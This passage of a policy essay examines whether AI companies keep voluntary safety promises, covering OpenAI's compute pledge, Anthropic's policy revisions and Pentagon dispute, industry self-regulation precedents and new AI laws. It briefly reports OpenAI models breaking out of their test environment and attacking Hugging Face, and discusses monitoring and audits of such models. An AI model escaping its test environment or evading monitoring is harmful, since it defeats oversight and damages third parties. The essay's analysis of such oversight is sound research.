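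Wan and colleagues could test directly whether publishing scores leads companies to disclose more. They could grade companies on all 100 indicators, publish the results for a random 50, and hold back the rest for a year. If companies then disclosed more about the published indicators than about the others, the published scores would be the most likely reason.

Companies' willingness to respond also seems to depend on who is asking. About 85% of the Munich signers gave some information to Warner, who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, but only 12 of the 27 answered the Brennan Center. Timing may explain part of the difference, since Warner wrote six months before the 2024 US election and the Brennan Center wrote a month after it.

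## What happens when keeping a promise becomes costly?

Many of the promises graded in scorecards are easy for companies to keep. A few have conflicted with a launch date, an angry customer's demands or another use for scarce chips, and companies have kept some of these and abandoned others. In one week of February 2026, Anthropic withdrew a promise to pause work that it couldn't make safe, but refused to give up two limits on how the US military could use its models.

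### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. The company promised in its announcement, *Introducing Superalignment*, to use a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then on the problem over the next four years.

OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20% of its computing power, but half a dozen people familiar with the team said it never got close to that share (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). Researchers could ask for extra chips between OpenAI's quarterly computing budgets, but the company's leaders routinely turned down Superalignment's requests. A New Yorker investigation, as reported by Tech Brew, put the team's share at 1% to 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

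Jan Leike, who co-led the team, said when he resigned in May 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Office politics may have made things worse. The team's other leader, Ilya Sutskever, had voted to fire Sam Altman in November 2023 and never came back to work after Altman returned. Five of Kahn's sources said the team had more trouble getting chips after that, though another said it had trouble from the start.

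OpenAI didn't answer Kahn's questions. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote publicly that they would emphasise testing models under development over theorising about future ones. That may be a sensible way to do safety research, but it doesn't explain what happened to the 20%. By then both of the team's leaders had resigned, at least six other safety researchers had left within months, and OpenAI had disbanded the remaining team of about 25 people.

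The promise was hard to check, even though it contained a number. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team whether it meant 20% a year for four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first and most of it at the end. On the last reading, the share the New Yorker reported was on schedule, and OpenAI would have had to provide another 14% to 17% in the fourth year. OpenAI had also dedicated the computing power to the problem rather than to one team, so it could try to count other teams' work. It could have settled the matter by publishing how much it used. OpenAI probably broke the promise on any reading, because it closed the main team three years early.

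Cost is a poor excuse for breaking the promise, because it became easier to keep as OpenAI grew. OpenAI had promised, over four years, 20% of only the computing power it had secured by July 2023. If its total grew fivefold, the promise would have come to 4% of the new total.

OpenAI also promised to test its models before releasing them, but a launch date made that promise harder to keep. Transformer cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI rushed its internal testing of GPT-4o into one week in 2024. A whistleblower told the Post that colleagues had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe to launch. The White House commitments set no minimum length for tests, so OpenAI probably complied with them.

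### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

According to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), two OpenAI employees emailed top executives, worried that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that testing had to go as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said that no extra security followed. Months later, in 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, and other organisations.

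OpenAI responded that it was committed to safety and acted promptly on reported problems. It had already conceded in its own account of the attack that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response," as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Staff concerns about the company's security practices date to before the launch of ChatGPT in 2022, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026).

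None of this proves that OpenAI broke a promise. It had promised in 2023 to look for dangerous behaviour before release, and the executives were hurrying to do that. The promise didn't cover the possibility that the tests themselves would be dangerous.

After the attack, OpenAI made much larger sacrifices. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run, despite growing competition and a possible stock market listing. It also delayed a model called Astra. In September, OpenAI introduced monitoring with a 20% compute cost, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. If the monitoring flags a problem and staff can't clear it within a set time, the run stops.

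Neither the slowdown nor a precaution that Anthropic took in April 2026 seems to have followed from an earlier promise. *OpenAI #16*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that Anthropic worked with leading cybersecurity companies to fix thousands of previously unknown software flaws found by its new model, Claude Mythos. Both cases are evidence that companies can be careful, but not that their promises made them so. OpenAI did far more about its security problem after it became public than when two employees pointed it out.

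NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that three dismissed employees feared the company might walk back a recent safety commitment. OpenAI said it had not abandoned the commitment and had fired the three for mishandling sensitive information.

### Stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to Claude Opus 4. The model's test results were ambiguous, and the company had a commercial reason to read them more favourably.

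To meet its own standard, Anthropic developed classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. In a post explaining a later revision of the policy, Anthropic (2026) calls the costs to the company "reasonable". It has since promised to maintain at least this level of protection for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its rivals do.

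In this case, a safety framework seems to have worked as intended, though most of the evidence comes from the company that wrote it. Anthropic's list of past versions shows that a new version of the framework took effect on 14 May 2025, the same month the company activated the safeguards. This slightly complicates the case, because whether Anthropic kept its promise also depends on how its actions compare with the earlier version.

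### Two limits on military use

Anthropic's limits on military use were terms of its Pentagon contract, worth up to $200 million. According to the court opinion summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the company had loosened its terms for national security customers but kept bans on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Fortune (2026) described a wider ban on any "lethal" or "kinetic" use, so Anthropic may have ended up defending narrower limits than it started with.

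In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department, which now calls itself the Department of War, to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) describes the department's threats to remove Claude from its systems, label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and force the company to drop its limits under the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private industry. Amodei pointed out that the last two threats contradict each other, since they treat the company as a danger but its product as essential.

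Anthropic refused on 26 February. Amodei argued that surveillance law hadn't caught up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a complete picture of anyone's life. He objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because today's models aren't reliable enough. He accepted that such weapons might prove critical to national defence and offered to help make the models more reliable, so Anthropic could drop this limit if he decides the models have become good enough.

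The department carried out the first two threats. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days. The department's contractors can't use Claude for defence work either.

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts, with mixed results. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude but couldn't punish the company for refusing its terms (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The majority found that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it performing authorised work (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can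 label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*).

The contract was small for a company whose leaked prospectus, Basu reports, laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. The label could cost Anthropic much more, because companies that do some defence work may find it simpler to avoid Claude altogether. The refusal may also have done little to restrain the military, which could turn to Anthropic's rivals.

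### The promise to pause

On the day Hegseth met Amodei, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The new version removed language that called the policy "a public commitment" not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless Anthropic's safeguards kept the risks acceptable. That language had implied a pause if the safeguards weren't ready, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI.

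The new policy also weakened other promises. It recommends that the whole industry protect model weights from state-backed thieves, instead of committing Anthropic to do so regardless. Under the old policy, once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to make a case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. The new threshold is a model that can compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one, and Anthropic no longer promises to make that case even when a model reaches it.

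In exchange, Anthropic promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering how dangerous its models are and why it decided to go ahead with them. It also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals, and will grade its own progress toward them. The company says these goals are not "hard commitments".

Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. Its thresholds were ambiguous, because models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge while slower laboratory studies remained inconclusive. Governments had done less than it had hoped. One company might also be unable to put the strongest safeguards in place alone, since the research organisation RAND had judged that stopping the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

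Anthropic's main argument was that if it stopped while others continued, less careful companies might take the lead. Suppose five companies each independently have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. If one company pauses, the chance falls to 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 7.8%. The company that pauses bears the whole cost, and the risk falls by less than a fifth. The risk might even rise if customers and staff move to a more reckless competitor.

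This is a reasonable argument against pausing unilaterally, but it doesn't justify everything Anthropic left out. Williams and Freund suggest that the company could have promised to maintain a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals, or to get board approval before deploying models above a certain level of ability. Such promises would demand fairly little of the company and be worth keeping even if no rival copied them. Williams and Freund also argue that if rivals are the problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation that binds everyone.

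Anthropic lost some trust over the revision. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises by AI companies worthless. Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. By June, several leading companies had weakened promises to pause, according to the Future of Life Institute's graders, though not necessarily because Anthropic had.

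### Was it a revision or a breach?

Companies argue that changing a policy openly is different from breaking it. Anthropic says its policy was always meant to be a "living document". Google could make a similar argument about removing its ban on weapons work, which it also did publicly and gave reasons for.

Williams and Freund give the best version of this argument. As they see it, if Anthropic couldn't make a model safe enough, it could pause and fall behind, formally keep the promise but use an escape clause to go ahead, or drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the last option, because a company that relies on an escape clause has an incentive to play down the extra danger from its own models. The old policy created a similar incentive, since declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

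The escape clause also makes it harder to call the revision a breach. In its original 2023 policy, Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless competitor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version allowed this if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. So by 2026 the promise to pause already depended on what others did, but the condition was in a footnote and many people thought the promise was firm. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic failed to correct them.

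Nobody appears to have shown that Anthropic trained or released a model in violation of the old version of its policy. The company says it changed the policy before reaching the levels where the hardest requirements applied, and it didn't lower its existing safeguards. Its defence on compliance is therefore fairly strong.

It holds up much less well when judged by its effect. A promise to pause only matters when the company would rather not pause. If the company can withdraw the promise as that moment approaches, the promise will never make it pause, even if it announces the change. Williams and Freund were less troubled by the revision than others were, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. If they were right, the revision changed little about what the company would do, but the old wording had led people to expect a pause for more than two years.

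Openness still has some value because, after Anthropic's announcement, employees could quit, customers could complain and legislators could stop relying on the promise. OpenAI gave no such notice about its 20% commitment, and its researchers found out when the company refused their requests for chips.

Readers also have to keep up with the changes. Anthropic revised its policy three times in the 29 months before version 3.0, then four more times in under five months, ending with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. Some of those revisions may be trivial or even make the policy stricter, but outsiders have to read each one to find out. The company publishes marked-up comparisons for most of them.

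### What separates the promises that held?

| Promise | How specific was it? | Who could see a breach? | What would keeping it cost? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: 20% of computing power | A number but no schedule | Mostly its own staff | A fixed amount of computing power | Probably broken |
| Anthropic: stricter safeguards | Defined safeguards, ambiguous threshold | Partly the public, through published tests | "Reasonable" costs, by its own account | Kept |
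| Anthropic: limits on military use | Two named uses | The customer, which wanted the limits gone | A $200 million contract and a government blacklisting | Kept |
| Anthropic: pausing if unsafe | "Acceptable" risk, with an escape clause | Mostly its own staff | Possibly its place among the leading companies | Withdrawn |

Specific wording seems to help, but a number isn't enough. OpenAI's promise had the most precise figure of the four, and it failed partly because nobody had said when the computing power was due. Anthropic's limits on military use contained no numbers, but both sides understood that a contract allowing "any lawful use" would remove them, so Anthropic couldn't reinterpret the limits while appearing to keep them.

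The cases provide less evidence about outside observers, because none of these promises had a fully independent observer. OpenAI's review of the Hugging Face attack shows how little an observer can do with limited access. In a letter to the company, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited a New York Times report that OpenAI had dictated the terms of an audit by METR and Redwood. The auditors got data on only one week of the models' rogue operation.

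Cost alone doesn't separate the groups either. Anthropic accepted a blacklisting but wouldn't risk a pause, while OpenAI failed to provide computing power that it could increasingly afford. What a company achieves by keeping its promise may matter more. Refusing the Pentagon's terms ensured that Anthropic's models weren't supplied for uses it objected to, whatever its rivals did, but a pause would have removed only Anthropic's share of the danger.

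Rivals' behaviour alone can't explain the two decisions of February 2026, because Anthropic faced uncooperative rivals both times. OpenAI also didn't wait for other companies to join it when it slowed down that summer. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for the whole industry to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. Anthropic had just argued, based on a 186-page risk report, that it didn't need to pause its most capable models as long as its safeguards held. The Next Web notes that this reversed the companies' usual roles. However, OpenAI's training pause lasted two weeks, which is much easier for a company to bear alone than a pause with no end date.

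All of these explanations rest on four promises by two companies, and cases that reach the press are not a random sample. Reporters will cover a company that defies the Pentagon but rarely one that runs a required test on time. Suppose companies make 100 promises, keep 90 and break 10. If reporters cover five of the broken promises and two of the kept ones, readers will see a failure rate of 71% when the true rate is 10%.

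The bias can also go in the opposite direction, because outsiders never hear about some breaches. When Kahn wrote about the 20% promise in 2024, OpenAI had been making departing employees sign agreements under which they could lose their shares if they criticised the company. Altman said that he hadn't known about the provision and that the company had never enforced it. But an employee deciding whether to talk to a reporter couldn't have counted on the company not to enforce it.

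## What has made voluntary promises hold?

A handful of promises by two AI companies can't show much about what makes a promise last. Other fields have longer records, and some have measurements of what companies did as well as what they published. Promises in those fields held best when outsiders could detect a breach and someone could punish it. The main exception is a 1974 pause in genetic research, which scientists complied with before anyone had written rules for it.

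### Responsible Care

US chemical companies made their best-known promise, Responsible Care, because the public blamed all of them for what the worst of them did. After a leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, polls showed that most Americans didn't distinguish one chemical company from another. Favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's trade association launched Responsible Care in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership.

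The programme had over 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. Members promised "ongoing reduction" of waste, for example, which a company could achieve by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress every year. A board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a company for falling short.

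King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They could do this because US law had required factories to report their toxic emissions since 1987. They followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies until 1996, weighting each chemical by how poisonous it was. To compare large plants with small ones, they calculated

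relative emissions = actual emissions − emissions expected for a plant of that size and industry.

Members' relative emissions improved more slowly than non-members' in the main comparison. When King and Lenox instead compared each company or facility with itself over time, the difference was no longer significant. This test is weak because it relies only on companies that joined or left during the period. But neither test showed any sign that membership made companies improve faster.

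The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, so Responsible Care would have looked much better in a study of members alone. A typical member could have truthfully reported large reductions and credited the program for them.

The companies that joined also tended to pollute more than others of their size and type. King and Lenox suggest that some may have joined because a poor performer looks better as one of 160 companies with the same public commitment. The earliest signers of the White House commitments, by contrast, had the highest scores.

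Responsible Care may have helped in a way that comparing members with non-members would miss. The industry as a whole improved faster after 1990, while members kept improving at about their old rate. One explanation King and Lenox offer is that the programme drew public attention to the companies outside it. But Congress also tightened the law on air pollution in 1990, which could also explain the faster improvement.

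Membership may, however, have reduced accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69%. They used regulatory pressure over pollution to predict which companies would join. This method works only if such pressure doesn't affect accidents except by leading companies to join, but a company that expects inspectors might well repair faulty valves, which could also prevent accidents. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate dropped to 0.66.

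Even the smaller estimate amounts to a benefit of about $180 million a year by their calculation. Members may have done better on accidents than on emissions because an explosion destroys the company's own plant and makes the news, while a slow leak mostly harms other people.

### What outside certification changed

Responsible Care later added some of the checks it had lacked. From 2005, every member had to be certified by outside auditors. Andrew King, one of the two researchers who had criticised the programme, lists impartial evaluation among the features of effective self-regulation in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*. He also lists a threat from campaigners or government that disciplines members, and a forum where members can change the rules.

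Certification doesn't seem to have helped much. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with non-members before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years.

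The most likely reason is that the auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting environmental goals and tracking progress, but the programme still set no emissions level that a plant had to reach. A company could therefore pass with an excellent system and modest goals. There may also have been less left to improve, because by 2002 US law already covered about three-quarters of what Responsible Care had originally asked members to do.

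The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017 and that nearly 1,200 of their facilities undergo outside audits. It gives no figure for non-members, so it can't show whether members improved more than other companies.

These results are discouraging for the White House accord of 2026, whose auditors will also assess controls. If a company's standard for "robust" monitoring requires only a monitoring team and a written procedure, an auditor can honestly approve a system that misses most of what goes wrong. The audit would be more useful if the standard also required results, such as catching a set share of planted test incidents.

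### Who picks the auditor?

The Indian state of Gujarat sets clear legal limits on pollutants, but auditors misreported plants' readings anyway. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to submit a yearly audit that includes these readings. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The written rules for auditors looked strict. They needed recertification every two years, couldn't work for the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report.

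The fees showed that something was wrong. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to try something else at about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. For those plants they changed four things:

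- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the engineers' earned more (52,500 rupees) than the least accurate ones (35,000).

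Near the end of the trial, the engineers also took readings at some of the plants that had kept the old system. Auditors there had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the engineers found that 59% did. Auditors had placed 73% of plants just below the limit, where a reading passes but isn't low enough to raise suspicion.

Across all the pollutants, the results were roughly as follows.

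| | Readings truly within the limit | Readings auditors reported as within it |
|---|---|---|
| Plant picks and pays the auditor | 56% | 85% |
| Random auditor, central fund, rechecks | 62% | 67% |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems in the same year reported more truthfully at the plants in the trial, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest people.

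Six months after the last audits, the plants in the trial also emitted 0.21 standard deviations less pollution than the comparison group. Part of that gap comes from a few extremely dirty comparison plants, and capping their readings at the 99th percentile reduces the estimate to 0.11. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The dirtiest plants had cut their emissions a lot but were still above the limit, and the rest had hardly changed.

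This fits how the regulator behaved. It reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, and in the year before the trial it had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the plants in the study. Truthful audits gave the worst polluters a reason to fear those penalties. In terms of the condition for keeping a promise, the trial raised the chance of detection where a serious penalty already existed.

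Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they can't say how much each contributed. They have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy mattered, since reported pollution jumped when the bonuses began. They doubt that some of the changes would work alone. For instance, a generous fee does little good if the plant can still replace a strict auditor with a lenient one.

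The AI companies that must engage an auditor by 31 December will choose and pay it themselves, as Gujarat's plants did. Their auditors won't necessarily lie, since they are better known than Gujarat's small firms and have more reputation to lose. But an auditor that wants next year's contract has the same reason to be lenient, and the vaguer standard makes leniency harder to catch. A particulate reading of 140 is false if the true figure is 250, whereas two honest experts could disagree about whether a company's controls are robust.

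The six signatories could copy most of the Gujarat system. They could pay into a shared fund, as the Brennan Center suggested for election promises, let someone else assign the auditors, and have a second team repeat a fifth of the tests. The main difficulty would be protecting company secrets, because with six companies and few qualified auditors, the same auditor would sooner or later work for two direct competitors. Accounting firms manage this with confidentiality rules, so it is more a reason for care than for letting companies choose their own auditors.

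The accord has no regulator like Gujarat's, though, and its auditors report to a committee of the company's own board. Directors would learn more from better audits, but a careless company would fear them only if the findings also reached someone who could impose a penalty.

### A regulator in the background

American nuclear power shows how an industry body can work with a regulator. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the political scientist Joseph Rees credits with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. The institute inspected its members' plants and twice gave its own assessment to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". In one of those cases, the commission ordered a shutdown.

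The institute also benefited from having few members. Government regulation limited competition between them, so a careful company had little fear of losing customers to a careless one. Frontier AI also has few companies, but they compete fiercely. The institute is a single case without a comparison group, so it can't show which of these features mattered most.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

In 1974 biologists paused some of the most exciting research in their field, though no regulator required it. They had just learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, had planned to work with genes from a virus linked to tumours, and a colleague worried that these might end up in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg put off the experiment because he couldn't be sure it was safe.

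In July 1974 he and other leading scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to do the same. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* explains that the letter covered two types of experiment. One gave bacteria antibiotic resistance that their species didn't already have. The other joined genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small loops of DNA that copy themselves inside bacteria.

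The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 150 scientists met at Asilomar, where the AI principles of 2017 also originated, and agreed to resume the work under strict conditions. Riskier experiments would need safer laboratories, with airlocks and showers for the most dangerous. Many would also need bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million was expected to survive outside the laboratory.

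*Asilomar and recombinant DNA* (Berg, 2004) and the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* both report that scientists universally observed the pause. Berg organised it, so he isn't a neutral witness, and no inspectors visited laboratories to check. Still, the field was small and its members followed each other's work closely, so a published breach would have been hard to miss.

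The pause had good compliance and probably changed what scientists did. Scientists were already doing or planning experiments of this kind, and many protested against the letter, so at least some would presumably have continued without it.

Money helps explain why the rules that followed the Asilomar conference held. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects and could withdraw its support. The day after the conference ended, an NIH committee adopted the scientists' recommendations as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. The NIH issued full guidelines in June 1976. According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), these were at first binding only on NIH-funded research, but other federal agencies then required the researchers they funded to comply.

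That left out companies, which paid for their own research. Some cities also wanted more say. Harvard and MIT agreed to suspend certain experiments while a citizens' board in Cambridge, Massachusetts, reviewed them, and in February 1977 the city council passed an ordinance. The ordinance is an exception to the statement in the National Library of Medicine's history that none of the legal controls proposed in the 1970s became law. A catalogue entry for the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant Molecule Technology* notes that the ordinance went beyond the NIH guidelines. Time's *Doomsday* called its standards "only slightly more strict" and reported that industry laboratories had been unregulated until then.

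The 1974 letter worked much better than the 2023 letter asking AI labs to pause. The biologists who signed it included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had carried out the first gene-cloning experiments, so they were giving up their own work. Most signers of the AI letter were not training giant models. The biologists also defined a short list of experiments and planned a conference to decide what came next.

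Above all, the Asilomar biologists had little money at stake. They risked losing a few months and perhaps a discovery. Berg doubts that their approach would succeed with modern controversies, which he says are often "beset with economic self-interest". A frontier AI company that paused could lose customers and investors, and no agency like the NIH pays for most of its research. Governments have some leverage as customers, but the Pentagon used its leverage to try to get Anthropic to remove safety limits.

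### Turning AI promises into law

Legislators in California, New York and the European Union have made some of what AI companies promised into legal duties.

California's SB 53 most directly holds companies to their safety promises. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. They can't punish employees who warn of catastrophic risks. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

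SB 53 doesn't specify what thresholds a company's framework should set. If a company makes a material change to its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. In February 2026, Anthropic could therefore still withdraw its promise to pause, since it published both. SB 53 makes it riskier for a company to ignore its framework quietly, but doesn't stop it from weakening the framework publicly.

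New York's RAISE Act is similar. Under the terms that Governor Kathy Hochul announced when she signed it in December 2025, companies have 72 hours to report an incident. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The EU combines a binding law with a voluntary code. Since August 2025, its AI Act has placed duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, and those with the most capable models must also assess and reduce severe risks. Companies that sign and follow the code of practice, published in July 2025, can use it to show that they comply with the act. Those that don't sign have the same duties but must show compliance in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

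| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act, with the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stays voluntary | The content of the framework, within broad headings | Much of the content of the safety plan | Signing the code |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| When penalties could begin | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2026 |

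For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, an EU fine of 3% would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. A $1 million fine is too small to make such a company delay a valuable model. But if it were found to have broken its own published policy, lawsuits and lost customers could cost it more than the fine.

All three laws are too new to have much of an enforcement record. By December 2026, California's had been in force for 11 months, the European Commission had been able to fine model providers for four months, and New York's penalties hadn't started. The state laws also face federal opposition. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

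### Do voluntary promises prepare for law or delay it?

Supporters of voluntary measures see them as a way to try out rules before making them compulsory. SB 53 fits this view. Companies had been writing safety frameworks since 2023, so California's legislators could require a document that already existed and whose weaknesses critics had described in detail. The NIH guidelines also began as a proposal by the scientists they would govern. US law covered 13% of Responsible Care's original activities in 1988 and about 75% in 2002. Regulators may have had their own reasons for most of those rules, but the programme didn't prevent them from being adopted.

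Critics say that promises reduce the pressure to legislate. The chemical trade association had an interest in reducing that pressure, since its founders wanted to protect members from harmful regulation. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that after the industry set up its self-regulatory body, an accident at one company did less harm to the others. The others would have deserved that protection if members had become much safer, but King and Lenox had found that members weren't reducing their emissions any faster, so part of the industry's gain may have been a better reputation for the same conduct.

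Delaying legislation can turn out well. Berg counts it as a success that the United States avoided restrictive national legislation on recombinant DNA. Scientists have since done hundreds of millions of experiments without any documented hazard to public health, so a strict law in 1976 would probably have hindered a lot of research and prevented little harm. But nobody knew that at the time, and the good outcome doesn't show that waiting is safe when a technology's dangers turn out to be real.

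A promise can also shape what a law says while postponing it. The 2026 accord may be an example, since its four layers would be easy to turn into a statute. It will have served as a prototype if the administration's task force recommends a law based on them. But critics will have a strong case if the task force cites the untested accord as the reason not to have a law.

### How AI differs

The small number of frontier AI companies should make promises easier to keep. King and Lenox studied about 1,500 chemical companies, and a small one could easily go unnoticed. Six companies signed the accord, and each can watch the other five. But with so few companies, researchers can't run a trial like the one in Gujarat, and one company breaking its promise matters much more.

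The pace of AI development makes voluntary promises harder to uphold. Biologists took almost two years to get from their letter to the NIH guidelines, and Responsible Care took 16 years to add compulsory certification. Anthropic, by contrast, was revising its safety policy every month or two in 2026. If an audit takes a year, the company may have already replaced the models it covers. Gujarat's auditors had an advantage because boiler chimneys change little from one season to the next.

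The harm is also harder to see in AI. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because the law made every sizeable plant report its emissions, whether or not it had joined. They thought a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries. AI has had no equivalent reporting requirement. Outsiders learned that models had broken into other organisations' systems largely because the AI companies disclosed it, and a company that monitors its models less will find fewer incidents to disclose.

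The incident reports that California now requires could be the start of such a record. They would be far more useful if the state also collected how many hours each company's models ran and what share of that time the company monitored. Without those figures, it is hard to tell whether a company that reports ten incidents has more dangerous models or monitors them more carefully.
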